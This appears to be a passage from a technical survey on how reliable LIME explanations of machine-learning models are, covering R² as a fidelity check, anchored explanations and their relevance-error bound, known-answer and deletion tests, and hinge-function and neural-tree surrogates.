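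Charts also become harder to read if some features are categories. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that a numerical feature's weight is then a slope per standard deviation, while a category's weight still compares the instance's category with the others. The lengths of the two kinds of bar aren't directly comparable.

Patel ran LIME without bins on a random forest that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest, so the bands were part of the model, not of LIME. With three equal-width bands, the age weight typically changed about three times as much as it did between two ordinary runs. With five or ten bands, the change was no larger than this noise. The top three features typically stayed the same throughout.

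That stability isn't necessarily a strength. A model with age bands changes its output in steps, and one explanation Patel considers is that a straight line fitted across several bands may average those steps out. Someone just below a step would want to know about it, but the slope for age would not reveal it.

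## Whether a good local fit shows that the weights are right

People who use LIME often cite a high R² as evidence that its weights are right. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* uses R² this way, averaging it over the test cases. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, take a high R² to indicate a "trustworthy representation" of the model's local behavior.

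R² compares the surrogate's errors with those of a constant:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where g is the surrogate and f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always returning f̄, and 1 means that it matches every output.

LIME computes R² on the same samples it used for the fit. This requires no extra queries, and those samples define the neighborhood the surrogate is supposed to describe. Scoring a fit on its own data usually inflates the score, but with 5,000 samples the effect is tiny. A ten-feature fit to pure noise would have an R² of only about 0.002. The bigger problem is that scoring the surrogate on new samples from the same neighborhood would not reveal its mistakes about the instance.

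An R² of 1 would show that the weights are right. The black box's output would then exactly equal the sum of the surrogate's terms, so each weight would be the change in output when that feature leaves its bin. If R² is below 1, the surrogate can be wrong in a small part of the neighborhood, and the instance may be in that part.

### An R² of 0.93 with the wrong feature on top

Suppose a loan model uses income, age and savings, which are independent of one another and expressed as percentile ranks between 0 and 1. For applicants whose age is at most 0.95, it returns 1 (approve) if income is above 0.75 and 0 otherwise. For older applicants, it applies the same rule to savings instead of income.

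The applicant is at 0.9 for income, 0.98 for age and 0.9 for savings, so the model approves the loan because of the savings. With LIME's default settings and enough samples:

| | Income | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| LIME weight | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |

LIME's chart shows income as contributing to this decision, but income had no effect on it. Both of the package's checks still look excellent, since R² is 0.93 and the surrogate and the model both return 1.00 for this applicant. The chart is wrong because over 96% of the proximity weight belongs to samples below the age cutoff, where income does decide the outcome.

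Even larger errors can go unnoticed when there are more features. With ten features and the default bandwidth, the instance's own cell holds about two millionths of the proximity weight, so the surrogate could be completely wrong there without any visible effect on R².

A low R² doesn't prove that the weights are bad either. For a linear model with equal coefficients, evenly spread features and a wide bandwidth, R² is about 0.57 if all the instance's values lie in the outermost bins and about 0.06 if they all lie in the middle bins. When the values are at the centers of their bins, the weights are 4/3 of the replacement effects in both cases, so they are equally good. R² differs only because separating an outer bin from the others captures more of a feature's variation than separating a middle one.

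### Anchoring the surrogate to the prediction

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish how well a surrogate fits its samples from how well it accounts for the prediction. They code every feature as +1 or −1 and scale the black box's outputs to lie between −1 and 1. They sample by flipping each feature of the instance independently with probability e^−σ/(1 + e^−σ), so a larger σ keeps the samples closer to the instance. For features with two equally likely values, LIME's proximity weights correspond to σ = 1/(2ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, so the default bandwidth for ten features gives a σ of only 0.09.

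An explanation w has at most k nonzero weights, including the intercept. For an instance x and a random sample z, the surrogate's outputs are w·x and w·z. The two errors are

fidelity error = E[ ¼(w·z − f(z))² ],

relevance error = E[ ¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x ].

The fidelity error is the usual average squared error, divided by 4. The relevance error covers only samples for which the surrogate gives the same output as it does for the instance. It measures how far the black box's outputs for those samples differ from its output for the instance. For a classifier, it is the share of those samples that the black box labels differently from the instance. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income of at least $65,000 and a low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means that the model would refuse 2% of the sampled applicants who meet both conditions.

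Koriche and colleagues require explanations to be *anchored*, which means that the surrogate must reproduce the prediction at the instance: w·x = f(x). This lets them derive a limit on the relevance error from the fidelity error:

1. Let A be the set of samples with w·z = w·x. Because of anchoring, the surrogate's output for all of them is f(x), so both errors measure the same squared difference within A.
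2. The fidelity error also includes samples outside A, which can only add to it. It is therefore at least P(A) times the relevance error, where P(A) is the probability of drawing a sample in A.
3. A includes every sample that matches the instance on all the features in the explanation. The chance of this is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k.

Together these steps give

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k · fidelity error.

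For k = 4:

| σ | Chance that a feature flips | Factor | Maximum relevance error if the fidelity error is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.06 |

At σ = 0, the guarantee is nearly useless, because guessing a label at random would be wrong only half the time. At σ = 3, a good fit is almost as good as a direct check of relevance. The bound works in only one direction, so an explanation with a poor fit may still have a low relevance error.

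Minimizing the relevance error directly would be better, but Koriche and colleagues prove that this is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so no efficient method is known. They instead minimize the fidelity error among anchored explanations, using either an exact solver or a faster approximation.

### LIME against anchored explanations

Koriche and colleagues tested LIME on small neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets. They explained ten cases per dataset, with five weights per explanation, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. All methods received the same samples, so the comparison mainly concerns how LIME fits its surrogate rather than where it samples. The "anchored" columns show the exact solver's results, or the best explanation it found within two minutes. Lower values are better throughout.

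| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification* | | | | |
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Heart Disease | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
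| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Speed Dating | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| Musk | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| *Regression* | | | | |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Forest Fires | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Seoul Bike Sharing | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Student Performance | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
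| NCI 60 Thioguanine | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME fits better on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error is worse on 15. The results vary a lot between the ten cases, so most of the individual gaps are uncertain, but nearly all are in the same direction. The fidelity errors come from fresh samples and differ by at most 0.005 from those on the samples used for the fit, so testing on new samples would not have revealed the problem.

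On the classification datasets, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity error of 0.25. LIME's error of 0.190 on Nomao is not much better, although it is lower than the anchored explanation's 0.227.

LIME missed the anchoring condition in all 160 cases, but an unconstrained regression will hardly ever reproduce a given number exactly, so the size of the gap matters more. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was above 1. Since the labels are −1 and 1, a gap that large usually means that the surrogate's output is closer to the wrong class for the case it is explaining.

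The guarantee doesn't cover LIME, because the guarantee's derivation assumes that the surrogate returns f(x) for every sample in A. With five weights and σ = 1, the bound's factor is 4.79. The relevance error of the anchored explanations was at most 1.95 times their fidelity error on every dataset. LIME's ratio was 4.00 on the NCI 60 data and 5.22 on the cancer drug data, which exceeds the bound.

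Using more weights didn't close the gap between LIME and the anchored methods. Koriche and colleagues varied the number of weights from one to eight on four datasets, and the anchored explanations improved at every step. LIME did worse at every size, by a factor of about 1.3 on California Housing and Student Performance and about 1.5 on Adult. On COMPAS, adding weights sometimes made LIME worse, and with eight weights its relevance error was about four times that of the exact solver. More samples didn't close the gap either, since the anchored methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000 on all four datasets.

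### What anchoring fixes

LIME's higher relevance error must come from which features it selects. Koriche and colleagues attribute the error to the missing anchor, but the gap at the instance can't be the direct cause. Adding a constant to the surrogate's intercept would close that gap without changing the relevance error, because w·z and w·x would change by the same amount.

A small example shows how anchoring can improve the selection. A model approves applicants (output 1) who meet at least two of three conditions, A, B and C, and refuses the rest (output −1). The applicant meets A and B but not C. At σ = 0, these two explanations fit equally well:

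| Features | Weights | Fidelity error | Surrogate's output for the applicant | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |

Fit alone gives no reason to prefer either pair, but only A and B reproduce the approval. A and B are also the better answer if features are judged by the effect of replacing them, because changing C alone would not affect the decision.

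But a low relevance error doesn't show that the weights are right. Weights of 1.2 for A and −0.2 for B would also be anchored and have a relevance error of 0, even though the negative weight suggests that meeting B hurt the applicant. Relevance depends on which features are in the explanation, not on the sizes or signs of their weights, except when weights cancel out.

The relevance error can also be low when an explanation names the wrong feature. In the loan example with income, age and savings, the LIME surrogate happens to be anchored. An explanation that names only income would have a relevance error of about 2.5%, because the model approves nearly all the sampled applicants with a high income. High income is therefore a reliable sign of approval in the neighborhood, but it isn't why the model approved this applicant.

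### Tests against known answers

A more direct test is to compare the weights with a known answer. Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between two of them, and the number of squared terms and interactions. They trained several kinds of models on each dataset, kept the best one, and scored LIME in two ways:

- **Direction:** how often the sign of a weight correctly predicts whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the true outcome. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.
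- **Strength:** how well the ranking of features by average absolute weight matches the true ranking.

LIME's direction score averaged at least 0.9 in the standard setup but fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets. Given the high average, Wang and colleagues seem to have turned off binning. With the default bins, about half of the signs would be wrong even for a feature that always raises the output.

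These scores are weaker evidence about LIME than they seem, because the known answer is the formula that generated the data, and the trained model may have learned something else. A perfect explanation of a model that had learned the wrong relationship would get a bad score. Models are more likely to learn the wrong relationship when features are correlated, since they can predict well from either feature, and correlation was the main cause of poor scores among the data properties tested.

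For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another. Both rankings could be right, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

Another weakness of the strength score is that Wang and colleagues got LIME's "true" ranking by running LIME on the formula itself. The score therefore measures whether LIME treats the model and the formula alike, and would not detect any distortion that affects both in the same way.

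They also raised the number of samples and the bandwidth to 10,000 each. On average, this improved the strength score but lowered the direction score. At a bandwidth that large, the slopes are no longer local, so they can fail to show the direction at a particular case.

To test LIME itself, researchers must use a black box whose formula they know. Amoukou and Brunel's switching models meet this requirement. On the simplest of them, only about half of LIME's top features belonged to the active formula.

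### What happens when the top features are removed

Researchers rarely know which features a real model relies on, so many of them use deletion tests, in which they replace the top-ranked features and measure the change in output. These tests don't depend on how well the surrogate fits, and they can reveal mistakes that R² doesn't. In the loan example, LIME's top feature, income, would do worse on this test than a feature picked at random. Replacing the applicant's income never changes the decision, while replacing the savings lowers the output by 0.75 on average.

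If replacing some features changes the output, that proves the model uses at least one of them, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that it ignores them. The replacement itself can also change the output, as when blacked-out patches push an image classifier towards "crossword puzzle".

Removing features one after another creates a further problem, because each result depends on what is already gone. Take the switching model, which returns 2x₂ if x₆ is negative and 5x₄ otherwise, at x₂ = 0.8, x₄ = 0.9 and x₆ = −0.4. The output starts at 1.6. A common score is the average output as the features disappear, and lower is supposed to be better:

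| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weights: x₄, x₂, x₆ | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Replacement effects: x₂, x₆, x₄ | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

LIME gets the better score even though it ranks an inactive feature first. Replacing x₆ switches the model to the other formula half the time, and x₄ then raises the output. If the score measured the absolute change from 1.6 instead, the ranking by replacement effects would score better.

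Restoring each feature before removing the next avoids this problem. But it also measures the replacement effects directly, so someone who wants those effects doesn't need LIME's weights.

### Surrogates that fit better by bending

If a straight line can't fit the black box, a more flexible surrogate may do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which builds its surrogate from hinge functions. A hinge such as max(0, x − 5) is flat up to 5 and then rises, and a sum of several hinges is a line with bends. HF-LIME samples from a ball around the instance, as LEMON does.

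Across five datasets, three kinds of classifiers and six bandwidths, HF-LIME's typical error was 64.8% below LIME's. LEMON, which still uses a linear surrogate, cut the error by 47%, so most of the improvement came with the change in sampling. HF-LIME's error was 32% below LEMON's. For a random forest on the diabetes data at a bandwidth of 0.1, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME.

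HF-LIME matched or beat LEMON in all but 2 of the 90 combinations. The larger exception was a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default bandwidth, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. For a naive Bayes classifier with the same data and bandwidth, both had an error of 0.001. The classifier's output was probably almost constant in that region, in which case a surrogate with no features would have fit about as well.

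These tests measured only fit, and the way HF-LIME turns its surrogate into feature scores could undo the benefit. It takes the coefficient of each hinge as that hinge's contribution, then combines the contributions of all the hinges for a feature. If combining means adding, a perfect fit can produce the wrong score:

| Black box | Surrogate | Slope at x = 8 | Slope at x = 2 | Score for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
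| x | 5 + max(0, x − 5) − max(0, 5 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance of x from 5 | max(0, x − 5) + max(0, 5 − x) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Both surrogates match their black boxes exactly. But the sum also includes the hinge that is flat at the instance, so the score doesn't match the slope in any of these cases. Counting only the active hinge, with the sign of its slope, would give the right answer.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate and report consistently better fidelity than with LIME's traditional surrogates. An ordinary tree sends each sample left or right at a sharp threshold. Their version starts from such a tree, replaces the thresholds with smooth transitions, then adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely.

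A tree could improve the explanation in the loan example because it can represent the exception for older applicants. The path for this applicant would be "age above 0.95, savings above 0.75". This helps only if the tree keeps that small branch and the user reads the path. A list of the tree's most important features overall would still have income at the top.

Besides fidelity, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure whether explanations stay similar between runs and between neighboring cases. The score for neighbors is the cosine similarity of their feature weights, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the explanations have no features in common. The switching model's slopes for x₂ and x₄ are (2, 0) on one side of x₆ = 0 and (0, 5) on the other, so correct explanations of two nearly identical cases on opposite sides would score 0.
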